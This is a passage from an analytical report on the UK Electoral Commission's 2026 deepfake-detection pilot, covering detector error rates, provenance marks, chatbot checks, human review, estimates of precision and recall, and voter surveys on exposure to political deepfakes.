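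The researchers did not test commercial products, and the speakers used Brazilian Portuguese in an echoing chamber, so a good commercial detector should do better on English speech. Detectors may be less accurate on Welsh, which candidates for the Senedd often use when campaigning. Even after retraining, the voice detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* were about 7% less accurate on other languages than on English, and developers have far less recorded Welsh to train on than Portuguese or Spanish.

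Detectors can also make more errors with some speakers than others, which matters to a regulator that must treat candidates equally. Gris and colleagues cite earlier research in which most of the voice detectors tested were biased by gender, age or accent, and wrongly flagged men more often than women. In their own test, the speaker's gender and region affected the results less than the program that made the fake and how much of the recording it altered.

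Other research shows that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on which program generated the speech. In *RVCBench* (2026), a test of voice-cloning systems, the detector AASIST had an equal error rate of 0% on speech from one generator and 57% on speech from another. A stronger detector's rate ranged from 1% to 29%. A single accuracy figure for "cloned voices" is therefore an average over the generators the tester chose. Tests also tend to lag behind new generators. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), the main voice benchmarks contained no speech from several generators released in 2024 and 2025.

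The NewsGuard audit is the most recent of these tests on products anyone can buy, though it covered only still images. In late April and early May 2026, Blachez and colleagues took 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war and used AI to make two more versions of each, one lightly touched up and one edited to change its meaning. They ran all 45 images through five commercial detectors and counted a score of 50% or more as a positive result for AI. The detectors classified authentic photographs as fake 13% of the time overall, and one of them, ScamAI, did so for six of the 15.

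Hive and another detector, Sightengine, classified all the authentic photographs correctly but did worst on the heavily altered ones, of which Sightengine flagged only five of 15. This is the same trade-off shown in the threshold table. Suppliers also seem to define "AI-made" differently, since their products flagged between 27% and 93% of the lightly edited images. The detectors gave conflicting results on 35 of the 45 images. Candidates routinely brighten a photograph or blur its background, so an election authority needs to know which definition its supplier uses.

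### Provenance data

A detector uses traces in the picture or sound to infer how a file was made. Provenance data records this more directly and comes in two main forms. Content credentials, an industry standard from the C2PA coalition, are signed records attached to a file. The signature lets software check who issued the record and whether the file has changed since. A watermark such as SynthID is a pattern in the image or sound itself that the right software can read.

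Credentials and watermarks work only if the generator adds them, they survive being shared on social media, and the person checking has software that can read them. Credentials are easy to lose because many ordinary ways of copying a file don't copy the attached record. Watermarks last longer but can also degrade. Some generators add neither, particularly those that people download and run on their own computers.

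A valid mark from a known generator is strong evidence that AI made or altered the file, but an analyst can conclude almost nothing from a missing mark. Lin and colleagues warn that labelling schemes could falsely reassure people that unmarked material is trustworthy. A mark is also not evidence of deception, since a captioned joke or a touched-up portrait may carry one.

On 2 August 2026, after the pilot had finished, new duties on marking took effect in California and the European Union for companies whose products generate synthetic media. California requires large providers to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer a free public tool for checking them. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, an investigation with the human rights group WITNESS, looked at 13 companies that month. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public tool,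 and only one of the other six companies' tools correctly identified all the test images made by its own company's generator.

Each company's tool may also recognise only that company's marks. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that California does not require companies to use a format that other companies' tools can read. Someone checking a suspicious image might therefore have to try one tool after another, and would still learn nothing if the image came from a generator that has no such tool.

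### Asking a chatbot

Many people who see a suspicious clip will ask a chatbot about it. For a 2026 study, Brennan Center researchers used AI tools to make fakes, including a forged government memo and a fabricated raid on a voter registration drive. They then uploaded the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots failed, and Norden told Hendrix that some falsely attributed images to real events or photographers.

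The researchers tested the chatbots again after the California law took effect. Only Google's Gemini read the provenance data. Its answers improved and became more cautious, explaining what it had found in the file and advising the user to check other sources. In October, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most chatbots were still not looking for the labels. Gemini improved by reading the provenance data, not by getting better at judging pictures, so the improvement would not help with a fake that lacked such data.

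Other tests had similar results. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists in 2025, and none correctly identified where the pictures came from. Full Fact found that Grok and one version of Gemini corrected their mistakes about AI-generated images of Earth only after it had published a fact-check, while two other versions of Gemini kept giving the wrong answer. A chatbot that depends on published fact-checks is little help in the first few hours after a fake appears, when the Commission hopes to act.

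These results come from consumer chatbots answering ordinary questions. Some specialised detectors use the same kind of model, and Lin and colleagues found that common kinds of file processing had little effect on most models that handle both images and text. A supplier could therefore reasonably build a detector on such a model, but an analyst should not treat a chatbot's opinion as a second test.

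### Finding the original, or asking the person shown

The most convincing evidence against a fake is often the original recording. To find it, an analyst can run a reverse image search on a frame from the video or search for a distinctive phrase from the speech. If the analyst finds the full broadcast and the candidate says something different in it, the analyst can show the two side by side, which the public will find much easier to understand than a confidence score.

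Chandra and colleagues used this method to decide which items in their collection were fake. Seven people looked for original sources, read fact-checks and examined the media for signs of AI. They discarded items they could not settle. A second person checked a sample of the labels and disagreed with the first on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio recordings and 9% of images, mostly over whether the evidence was good enough to decide. The researchers concluded that trained analysts should reach at least 90% accuracy. They based that estimate on how often people agreed, so it does not account for items that both people labelled wrongly.

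The method needs time and a public original. It works well for the Starmer videos because news organisations keep the footage that the makers reused. It can't work for a wholly synthetic voice recording that someone presents as a secret tape, since there is no original to find. The analyst can still check whether the candidate was in the supposed place at the supposed time, unless the recording is too vague to indicate a place and time. A skilled mimic can also produce a misleading recording without AI, and a detector's correct finding that the voice is human would then be falsely reassuring.

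Original sources can also show that a clip is genuine. In the Netanyahu case, people established that the video was real, despite the detector's score, by comparing it with other pictures and videos of the same café.

The person shown can often help quickly. A candidate who has supposedly withdrawn can confirm that they are still standing. A denial of offensive remarks is weaker evidence, but the candidate may be able to supply stronger evidence, such as a diary entry, the names of witnesses or their own recording of the event. Asking also warns them about the clip.

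### The Home Office's tests of detectors

The government has been comparing detectors since 2024, when the Home Office, the technology department (DSIT), the Alan Turing Institute and the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) set up a Deepfake Detection Challenge. ACE's *Unmasking deception* (2024) lists election interference among the risks. The organisers held workshops on policy and technology, then published problems for companies and researchers to work on. Teams showed their solutions in London that July to more than 200 people from across government, including staff from Ofcom and the Ministry of Defence, according to ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024). According to the headline of Identity Week's *ACE leads the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, the challenge created two million "assets", presumably media files for training and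 testing detectors.

A further challenge in 2026 combined benchmark tests with a live event in January, according to *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*, a page from CREST, a British centre for security research. Microsoft hosted the four-day event, which had more than 350 participants, including Interpol. Teams had to sort real, fake and partly manipulated recordings under time pressure, and election security was one of the scenarios, according to the UK government's 5 February announcement, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*.

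In the same announcement, the government promised a "deepfake detection evaluation framework", a consistent way to test different products and find their gaps. Two weeks later, the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* named ACE among the bodies working on it and said the tests covered impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images. The government intends to use the results to set standards for industry. It does not seem to have published any results from the framework or the challenges, so outsiders can't tell which detectors did well or how hard the tests were.

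The Commission apparently chose its detectors before it could have used the new framework. When Rangarajan told MPs on 13 January about the Home Office's assessment, the live event had not yet taken place, so he must have meant either the 2024 challenge or benchmark tests that came before the event.

### What is public about the pilot's detector

The Commission has not named the detector or its supplier. It also does not appear to have published an error rate, the threshold or any results from its own tests. Little has been made public about how the software worked beyond the outline Rangarajan gave Eichler, of confidence scores followed by human review. Sarah Mackie, head of the Commission in Scotland, acknowledged that the software could not always give complete certainty, according to Briefly's *Software tackling deepfakes to be piloted for Scottish and Welsh elections*, a summary of the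 Guardian's January report.

As with the list of platforms, there is a case for keeping the product's name secret, since someone could test a fake against a known detector before posting it. The Commission could still publish how often its detector missed fakes and wrongly flagged real clips, without naming the product or describing the clips it misclassified.

An authority choosing a detector can produce those figures by running its own test. It would need genuine clips of local politicians, including little-known ones and Welsh speakers, and fakes from current generators. It should download all the clips from the platforms it plans to monitor, so that they have the same compression as real posts. It should test the whole system, including the rules for combining scores and for handling files that produce no score.

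The test also has to be large enough. Hive and Sightengine wrongly flagged none of NewsGuard's 15 authentic photographs, but a detector that wrongly flags as many as 18% of real images would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 15. To be similarly confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 genuine clips with no false positives. Collecting them is tedious but not difficult, because politicians post thousands of genuine videos of themselves. Collecting fakes is harder because a set made in January may not include the generator people are using by May, so the authority would have to add new fakes and repeat that part of the test during the campaign.

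## Human review and what the pilot counted

During the pilot, an analyst had to review an item before its confidence score could lead to a removal request or a public correction. "The technology supports our judgement, it doesn't replace it," Rangarajan told Eichler. This was also the Commission's general policy. International IDEA's profile, which Arizona State University hosts, describes human oversight of every process in which the Commission uses AI.

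### Why software could not decide alone

Real posts heavily outnumber fakes, so if the Commission had acted on flags automatically, it would have asked companies to delete a lot of real speech in the weeks before a vote. Also, if the Commission wrongly called a genuine recording fake, a dishonest candidate could cite a neutral regulator when denying remarks they had made.

The tools were not mature enough to remove this risk. A government-commissioned report published in March 2026 found that British deepfake detection technology was still at an early stage and that suppliers had limited training data, according to MLex's *Companies offering deepfake detection tech still face hurdles, UK report finds* (2026). Detection, however accurate, also cannot establish whether a clip would mislead anyone.

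### What the analyst has to decide

The analyst has to judge whether an item is synthetic, whether it misleads, and whether it is serious enough to act on. Synthetic items can differ on the last two. Full Fact and the University of Westminster studied 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 94 gave people a substantively false or misleading understanding, while the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. Only 46 had substantial potential to contribute to specific consequences, such as unrest, financial loss or harm to health.

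The Commission could not adopt Full Fact's test of harm unchanged, because the test counts influence on political attitudes as a harm, and ordinary campaigning has the same aim. An election regulator needs a narrower test, such as whether a clip might keep people from voting or lead them to reject a candidate over words the candidate never said. It would also make sense to consider how fast the clip is spreading, how close polling day is, and whether a public correction would bring a little-seen fake to a much larger audience.

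Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that ministers recently rejected such a ban, saying there was no "reliable" way of telling what is real online. That is too pessimistic for some clips, since an analyst who finds the original broadcast can show exactly what someone changed. The analyst may not need to know whether a video making a false claim about voting is synthetic, because a wrong polling date is wrong whether an AI or an actor reads it out.

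A supposed secret recording of a candidate is the hardest case, because it has no public original to compare it with and is misleading only if it is fake. Sometimes the analyst won't be able to tell. The Commission could still warn the candidate that the clip was circulating, but it would have no basis for publicly calling it a deepfake.

### How well people spot deepfakes

People are not good at detecting deepfakes by eye or ear. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Diel, Lalgi and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, not reliably better than guessing. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who correctly identified the fakes 73% of the time. Listening to fake examples beforehand helped only slightly. In Britain, only 3%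 of respondents to a YouGov poll for Full Fact said it was very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh, Epstein and colleagues asked people to judge videos, then showed them a detector's prediction and let them revise their answers. The predictions improved accuracy overall, but incorrect ones often made people less accurate. This is a particular problem for a monitoring system, because analysts see only clips the software has already flagged. To reduce the risk, the analyst could record a judgement before seeing the score, or a second analyst could review the clip without it. The Commission has not said whether it did either.

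These experiments mostly tested members of the public, who could not investigate a clip as an analyst can. They also used older fakes, and current ones are probably harder to spot. Chandra and colleagues' estimate that trained analysts are at least 90% accurate is more relevant, because their reviewers could look for original sources. But if analysts misjudged 10% of the pilot's 147 flags, that would be about 15 items, more than they referred. A second review is therefore worthwhile even with skilled staff, especially before the Commission publicly calls something fake.

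### The strain of the work

According to Ball, Rangarajan said in October that looking at the flagged items was "not a terribly pleasant job in some cases". The pilot's scope included sexualised fakes, and political deepfakes can also contain racist or violent material. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues surveyed people who review harmful content for a living in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of them. Those who saw distressing material more often tended to be more distressed.

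The Commission's analysts had a much lighter load. The 147 items over about two months average two or three a day, though they may have come in bursts. Some of the usual ways of protecting reviewers work badly for deepfakes. Blurring the picture or muting the sound makes abuse easier to bear but hides the details an analyst needs to examine. Analysts could first read a transcript and look at a small, blurred preview, then play the full clip only if the decision depends on it. A general election would probably bring more items, so the Commission would need enough analysts to take turns.

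### From three million posts to ten referrals

The software flagged 147 of about three million posts, or about one in 20,400, according to Rangarajan's October count. The Commission referred the ten that he called "really quite misleading", or about one post in 300,000.

By comparison, Full Fact used AI tools to go through 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts during the 2024 general election campaign. Its staff produced about 217 verdicts, or roughly one for every 660 items. Full Fact was checking false claims of every kind, most of which can be made without AI, so the difference mainly reflects the pilot's narrow target.

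The pilot's precision for serious cases was 6.8% (10 of 147 items). Its precision for deepfakes could be very different, because the Commission has not said how many of the other 137 items were synthetic. Some may have been harmless deepfakes, such as captioned jokes. If all ten referred items and 60 of the others were deepfakes, the detector was right about 70 of 147, or 48%. If all 147 were deepfakes, it made no false positives.

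A precision of 6.8% is acceptable for a system with human review. Analysts had to look at about 15 flags to find each serious case, which is manageable when there are only 147 flags. The percentage is only a rough guide to future elections because it is based on ten serious cases. Allowing only for chance, the long-run precision of a similar system under similar conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

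The small number of flags is more surprising than the precision. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of real posts, three million posts would produce about 30,000 false positives. The pilot produced at most 147, so it wrongly flagged no more than about one post in 20,000. No published test of a commercial detector shows an error rate nearly that low, so the system must have filtered posts much more strictly than a typical detector would.

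It could have done so in several ways. Many of the three million posts were probably plain text, with nothing for a deepfake detector to examine, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would produce 147 false positives from just 14,700 real clips. The Commission may have set a very high threshold, or counted only items that also mentioned a candidate or the voting process. The contractors' staff may have removed obvious mistakes before anyone counted the flags.

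The system may also have required two detectors to flag the same clip. If each wrongly flagged 1% of real clips and their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.01%, or 300 in three million. In practice the reduction would be smaller because the same poor-quality clips tend to cause errors in different detectors. Requiring both flags also misses more fakes, since two detectors that each caught 80% of fakes independently would both flag only 64%.

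### How many deepfakes the pilot missed

The pilot found ten serious deepfakes, assuming that all the referred items were deepfakes. Its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many existed. The published counts are equally consistent with 50% recall, where the system missed ten of about 20, and 10% recall, where it missed 90 of about 100.

Analysts may have dismissed some fakes that the software flagged, in addition to those that the search or the detector missed. If the search and the detector together found 48% of serious deepfakes, and analysts correctly judged 90% of those, overall recall would be 43%.

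An election authority can test the detector and the analysts by adding known fakes to the stream of collected posts, without publishing them, and counting how many the software flags and how many the analysts identify. Airports similarly test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. The analysts should not know which items are tests, but a supervisor must, so that nobody sends a platform a removal request for a post that does not exist.

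If the system caught 160 of 200 planted fakes, its estimated recall would be 80%, with a margin of error from about 74% to 85%. That figure would apply only to fakes like the planted ones, and it would not measure how well the search finds fakes, because the authority added the planted ones to posts it had already collected. To test the search, the authority could compile a list of fakes that other people had found and check how many the search had collected.

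The other method is to check a random sample of the posts that the software did not flag. This uses real material, but serious deepfakes are so rare that a small sample would be almost useless. If analysts checked 3,000 posts and found no deepfakes, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 3,000 missed deepfakes among three million posts. To be 95% confident that the system had missed fewer than 100, they would need to check about 90,000 posts and find none. At a minute each, that would take one person about 40 working weeks.

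The sample would be more efficient if analysts checked more of the clips most likely to be fake. For example, if 20,000 clips scored just below the threshold, and analysts checked 1,000 of them at random and found two serious deepfakes, they could estimate about 40 in the whole group. They would still need to check some low-scoring clips, because a new generator might make fakes that the detector confidently classifies as real. Any such estimate also depends on analysts recognising the fakes they check.

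### The finding that deepfakes were not widespread

The Commission drew a general conclusion from the pilot before it gave the counts. It published its report on the English elections in September 2026, and Lowther (2026) wrote in *Learning from the 2026 elections* that the pilot had found no evidence that political deepfakes were widespread.

For the posts the pilot collected, this conclusion holds even if recall was poor. A recall of 10% would mean about one serious deepfake in 30,000 posts, and 1% would still mean only one in 3,000. But the figures do not cover private messages or any platform that the pilot left out. They also count posts rather than viewers, so one video with two million views adds less to the total than 1,000 videos with 100 views each, even though it reaches far more people.

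Rangarajan said in October that the ten posts "didn't really have a giant effect". He may well be right, but he did not say how many views the posts got or how the Electoral Commission judged their effect. The Commission promised at the launch to track the impact of deepfakes, so it may have this information.

### What the Commission has not published

The Commission has also not named the platforms, said how many of the three million posts contained audio, video or images, or explained whether it counted copies separately. These details would change how people should interpret the results. For example, the ten items could be copies of one deepfake video that was spreading, or ten different clips made to mislead people.

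The Commission has also not described the ten items. It has not said how many were about voting and how many were about candidates, which elections they concerned, or whether they appeared before polling day or during the weeks of monitoring that followed. Nor has it given the time between each clip's first appearance and the analyst's decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the system was close to Rangarajan's three-hour target.

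The outcomes of the referrals are not public either. Rangarajan did not say how many of the ten went to platforms and how many to the police, whether the platforms removed any, or whether the police opened an investigation.

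## How the count compares with what voters and fact-checkers saw

The Commission's analysts found ten seriously misleading items during the pilot, yet surveys from the same year imply that millions of people thought they had seen a political deepfake. The survey results differ a lot, mainly because the surveys had different respondents and questions.

### What the surveys asked

The highest figure comes from the think tank Demos, working with the polling company Opinium. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reported that 30% of respondents had seen a deepfake or an AI-generated video, audio clip or image of a candidate or politician online before the elections. Cooke reported that 39% were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake. If both figures come from the same question, about three in ten respondents said they had not seen one.

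The word "voters" in the headline is slightly imprecise. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* describes an online survey of 2,005 adults from across the UK, with extra interviews to bring the Scottish and Welsh samples up to 1,000 each. The UK sample therefore included people in Northern Ireland and in parts of England that had no election on 7 May, though they could still have seen a fake of the prime minister.

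The Commission's own surveys produced much lower figures, about one in ten in England and 12% in Wales. Lowther and Betteley, who reported them, did not give the sample sizes or the exact questions. The Commission does not seem to have published a Scottish figure by early December. It said in its *Post count statement* (2026) that it would "now collect evidence from voters" and report in the autumn, so its surveys in England and Wales probably took place after polling day, whereas Opinium finished the day before.

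| Survey | People asked | Dates | What they were asked about | Share who had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2024 (Electoral Commission) | Voters, after the general election | 2024 | Seeing or hearing a deepfake | About 25% |
| Demos, 2026 (Opinium) | 2,005 UK adults aged 18 and over | 30 April to 6 May | A deepfake or AI-generated item about a candidate or politician | 30% |
| Commission, England 2026 (Lowther) | Sample size not reported | Probably after 7 May | Deepfake material | About 10% |
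| Commission, Wales 2026 (Betteley) | Sample size not reported | Probably after 7 May | Deepfake material | 12% |

### Whether exposure fell after 2024

Taken at face value, the Commission's figures mean that exposure to deepfakes fell by more than half in two years. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop of 13 to 15 points. If each survey covered about 1,000 people, the random sampling error in each figure would normally be no more than three points.

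Differences between the surveys could easily account for it, though. Demos got 30% and the Commission about 10% when they asked about the same elections, a bigger gap than between the Commission's 2024 and 2026 figures. Wording probably matters a lot because so many people are unsure what they have seen. In 2024 Ofcom found that 46% of people were not sure whether they had seen a deepfake, according to Full Fact's written evidence to MPs. When nearly half could plausibly answer either way, a small change such as offering a "not sure" option can move the result by many points.

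The elections also differed. The 2024 campaign covered the whole country and was a contest between well-known party leaders, while most candidates in England in 2026 were standing for local councils. People may have seen less political material of any kind in 2026. The Commission's other results are slight evidence against that explanation. More than half of respondents in England and in Wales reported seeing misinformation in 2026, not much below the 2024 figures of 61% for misinformation about parties' policies and 52% for misinformation about candidates. But the questions behind these figures may also have differed between the two years.

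Age can explain very little of the difference between the Welsh and English figures. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, who could vote in Wales but not in England, are only about 3% of people aged 16 and over. Even if all of them had seen a deepfake, including them would have raised the Welsh figure by less than three points.

Full Fact's fact checks suggest that AI fakes in general became more common over the period. Its staff suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks they published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. By October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything they checked, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). These fact checks cover every subject, from health to war, and depend on what the staff choose to investigate, so they can't show what happened to political deepfakes. For now, the fall in the Commission's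 figures is weak evidence that fewer people are seeing deepfakes. For a convincing comparison, the Commission would need to ask the same question of a similar sample after the next general election.

### How ten items and millions of sightings can both be true

The best-supported explanation is that the surveys covered more kinds of material than the pilot did. Demos asked about anything AI-generated that showed a politician, which includes captioned jokes, obvious caricatures and a party's own adverts. The pilot's ten items were only those the Commission considered misleading enough to refer. Demos asked about politicians as well as candidates, so the thousands of videos with a fake Starmer voice-over would count. Respondents may also have been thinking of clips from before the pilot started in mid-April, or of something a friend sent them on WhatsApp, which the pilot could not monitor.

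One post can also have a very large audience. Full Fact told MPs that in the 2024 campaign, a single post of an audio clip in which Starmer supposedly said he hated Liverpool had more than 400,000 views by 1 July. A few successful posts could account for the Welsh result, since 12% of adults in Wales is only about 300,000 people. They are much less likely to explain the Demos result. Thirty per cent of UK adults is more than 16 million people, so ten posts with no overlap between their audiences would each have needed over 1.6 million British viewers. Rangarajan probably wouldn't have played down the effect of posts with audiences that large.

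The 2024 election had a similar mismatch between the number of known fakes and the number of people who reported seeing one. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation in the UK, while about a quarter of voters reported encountering a deepfake. Each case may have involved many posts, so the 16 cases are not directly comparable with the pilot's ten items.

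People also misjudge what they have seen. In the Demos survey, 38% of respondents were confident that they could identify a deepfake and 43% were not. During the 2024 campaign, the leaflet photograph of Mark Matlock, a real Reform UK candidate, looked AI-generated, and social media users speculated that he did not exist.

When something is rare, even a modest rate of such mistakes can account for most of the sightings reported in a survey. Suppose that 3% of people saw a political deepfake and half of them recognised it, while 9% of everyone else mistook genuine content for a deepfake. About 10% would report a sighting, as in England, and most of them would be wrong. These percentages are invented, and no one has measured the real ones for May 2026. The opposite error matters just as much, because someone fooled by a good deepfake will say they have not seen one. A survey therefore cannot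 show how many deepfakes the pilot missed.

Some evidence also suggests that people fake national politicians more often than local candidates. The synthetic or suspected clips that Full Fact described from 2024 include Starmer and Wes Streeting, then the shadow health secretary, and the 2026 cases include sitting MPs. If the pilot's search concentrated on candidates, it would have missed some fakes of national politicians. But fact-checkers and journalists also pay more attention to famous people, and nobody seems to have published a count of fakes by type of politician. Less prominent candidates are at risk too. The researchers who found AI images and invented quotations in the Gorton and Denton by-election told PoliticsHome that misinformation was more common there than in areas without an election. However, that was a closely watched contest for a Commons seat, so it is weak evidence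 about an ordinary council ward.

### What Full Fact found during the campaign

Full Fact spent five weeks on the May elections and published more than 15 fact checks. Its software monitored the social media accounts of over a thousand candidates, according to Full Fact's *Glasgow candidate’s ‘illustrative’ AI campaign videos don’t show real events*. They made up about 4% of those standing.

Its review of the campaign describes four cases involving AI or suspected AI:

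- Someone made a fake image of Sarah Pochin, a Reform UK MP.
- A fake video supposedly showed people in the street saying that they would vote for Reform or another party, Restore.
- An independent candidate in Glasgow Southside shared two AI-generated videos of himself meeting voters, speaking at rallies and visiting a school. He labelled them "illustrative" and told Full Fact that the events were not real.
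- The Scottish National Party edited a photograph of its leader, John Swinney, to make a billboard behind him clearer. The edit left distortions, and some people concluded that the whole picture was fake, although the event had taken place. The party did not directly confirm whether it had used AI.

Only the Pochin image closely resembles what the pilot was looking for, and Pochin's seat in the Commons was not up for election. The street video would mislead viewers about public opinion, but it does not falsely depict a candidate. The Glasgow videos are the hardest to classify. They are technically deepfakes because they show a real person doing things he did not do, but he made them to promote himself. The Commission told Full Fact that it expected campaigners to label AI-generated material clearly and not mislead voters with it. Anyone who saw the videos could reasonably have answered yes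 to Demos, while an analyst at the Commission might reasonably have decided that the label was enough.

Full Fact's biggest investigation of the campaign was about leaflets rather than AI. Its staff found more than a dozen with misleading, unsourced or unreliable claims about how people were likely to vote, often presented as bar charts. Bar charts also accounted for over 40% of the tips readers sent in, followed by claims about councils' work on matters such as potholes and bins (Full Fact, 2026). Readers who send in tips are not a representative sample, and it is easier to photograph a leaflet than to recognise a cloned voice. But the pattern is consistent with Full Fact's annual report, which, according to Gulf Today, concluded that people use genuine information misleadingly more often than they invent it.

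Such material can reach a large audience. In *Fake News, Real Concern*, Carman (2026) describes a Facebook advert that Reform UK ran against Anas Sarwar, the Scottish Labour leader, during a 2025 by-election. It combined selectively edited footage with text claiming that Sarwar had said he would "prioritise the Pakistani community", which he does not say in the original. According to Carman, the advert cost £20,000 to £25,000 and was shown over a million times.

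AI also gave voters false information that never appeared in a post. Demos tested chatbots on a single day before the Scottish election, and more than a third of their answers contained factual errors, Lepper reported. ChatGPT got the election date wrong by over two months, and Replika, a companion chatbot, made up an expenses scandal. One in five people in the survey had used an AI service to find out about the elections. A wrong date is the kind of falsehood the Commission most wants to correct, but social media monitoring cannot find it in a chatbot's answer because only the person who asked sees it.

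### How much AI-made falsehood could cause harm

Full Fact's study with the University of Westminster is the most detailed British attempt to separate harmful AI fakes from trivial ones. The researchers used a model for assessing the risk of harm from an earlier four-year project. For each of 112 items, they considered whether it would leave people with a substantively false understanding and, if so, what that might lead them to do. They counted both harm from a single item and harm that builds up through repeated exposure to similar claims.

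The items included video, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots, and people in the UK had seen them tens of millions of times. The researchers judged that 46 of the items (41%) could contribute to a specific harm and that the other 66 had little or no such potential.

The possible harms fell into eight fields:

1. serious unrest or vigilante violence
2. abuse bad enough to affect someone's health or behaviour
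3. financial loss through scams
4. damage to individual or public health
5. weaker public engagement with the police and courts
6. attitudes to climate issues that affect policy
7. susceptibility to harmful conspiracy theories
8. social and political attitudes that influence events

The researchers also estimated who would be affected. Full Fact lists 39 outcomes that could affect much or all of society, ten that could affect a particular group (such as Jews, Muslims or trans people), eight that could affect individuals from no particular group, and one that could affect a specific person. There are more outcomes than the 46 items because some items could do harm in more than one way.

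The study helps explain the kinds of harm AI fakes can do, but it can't show how common harmful ones are. The researchers describe their collection as a snapshot, and it ends on 31 March 2026, before most of the May campaign. They also assessed potential consequences rather than actual harm. Their 41% isn't comparable with the roughly 7% of the pilot's flags that analysts referred, because every item in the study was already known to be misinformation, while the pilot's flags were whatever the software marked as suspicious. None of the eight fields is specifically about preventing people from voting, though influence on political attitudes comes closest.

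### How worried Scottish voters were

The Scottish Election Study, a university research project, surveyed people about deepfakes before the campaign. YouGov interviewed 1,517 people in Scotland aged 16 and over between 11 and 18 February 2026. A random half, about 735 people, said how much influence they expected four threats to have on the election result: AI-generated fake news, deepfakes, foreign trolls and "dark money" (political funding from hidden sources).

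Nearly everyone had heard of AI-generated fake news, and most expected it to have at least a fair amount of influence. Awareness of deepfakes was also high, and many people were concerned about them. By contrast, about 30% had never heard of dark money. Awareness of the AI threats varied little with age. People who would vote No in an independence referendum were less likely to have heard of these threats, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and social grade.

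Worry varied more by party. Labour voters were the most concerned about the four threats overall, and Reform UK voters were the least concerned, with an average at or below the middle of the scale. Carman thinks people worry about manipulation mainly when they believe others are using it against their own side, and suggests the Sarwar advert may explain Labour voters' greater concern. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it, and it does not fit easily with Carman's conclusion that concern about these threats crosses political divides.

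People who were more worried were also less satisfied with how democracy was working in Scotland, even after the researchers allowed for party, views on independence, age, gender and social grade (β = −0.25). If β is a standardised coefficient, as it usually is, people one standard deviation more worried were on average about a quarter of a standard deviation less satisfied, which is a modest but clear relationship. Carman points out that the cause could run either way, since people who already distrust the system may be more ready to believe that someone is manipulating it.

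### Effects on votes and on trust

No one has shown that a deepfake changed a British election result. CETaS found "no conclusive evidence" that AI tools had done so in 2024, and Full Fact told MPs that a single piece of content was unlikely to sway significant numbers of voters. But according to Ball, Rangarajan said in October that a British version of the fake Connolly withdrawal would "move a significant amount of votes". Connolly won, but we don't know whether she lost votes because of the fake.

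Small effects would be very hard to detect. Researchers would have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who did not, and no such study of the May elections seems to exist. A national survey would not detect the effect of a clip that changed 50 votes, but 50 votes can decide a council seat. Turnout figures show no sign that fakes kept large numbers of people at home. Turnout reached 51.7% in Wales, a record for a Senedd election, and in England it was the highest for a decade at comparable local elections.

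There is more evidence about trust, but most of it is self-reported. In a YouGov poll of UK adults at the end of March for Full Fact's annual report, 80% were concerned about political misinformation. Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* reports that 48% of those concerned, or about 38% of all adults, said misinformation had affected their trust in institutions over the past year. Gulf Today gave the 48% as a share of the whole public, but Newswav's version is probably right because it is more specific about who answered. The question covered misinformation in general, so the answers can't show how much of the effect came from AI.

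In the Commission's surveys, 86% of people in Wales and 73% of eligible voters in England were confident that the May elections were well run. Many people seem to distrust what they see online but still trust the way elections are run.

That distrust can also help dishonest politicians. CETaS found that some people were unsure whether election content was real even after fact-checkers had established that it was a deepfake. Full Fact warned that when everyone expects fakes and few can identify them, a politician can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The pilot could not have counted this harm, because the recording would be real.

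Deepfakes may also discourage people from standing. Full Fact told MPs that fake pornography of female politicians could make other women less willing to enter politics. Lowther reported that a third of the candidates who responded to the Commission's research on the English elections had considered not standing because of harassment, intimidation or fear of future abuse. That figure covers abuse of every kind, and the share that involved deepfakes is not known.

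## Alerting candidates, correcting the record and asking platforms to remove posts

Once an analyst confirms that an item is misleading, the Commission can issue a warning, publish a correction, request the item's removal and refer it to the police, separately or in combination. Any of these responses can backfire, and the best choice depends mostly on the item's subject and how many people have seen it.

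### Warning the candidate or party

Alerting the candidate is the mildest response. It removes no posts and needs no help from a platform, and the Commission can do it before it is sure that a clip is fake. The candidate can then reply in their own words, so the Commission doesn't have to say publicly what the candidate believes.

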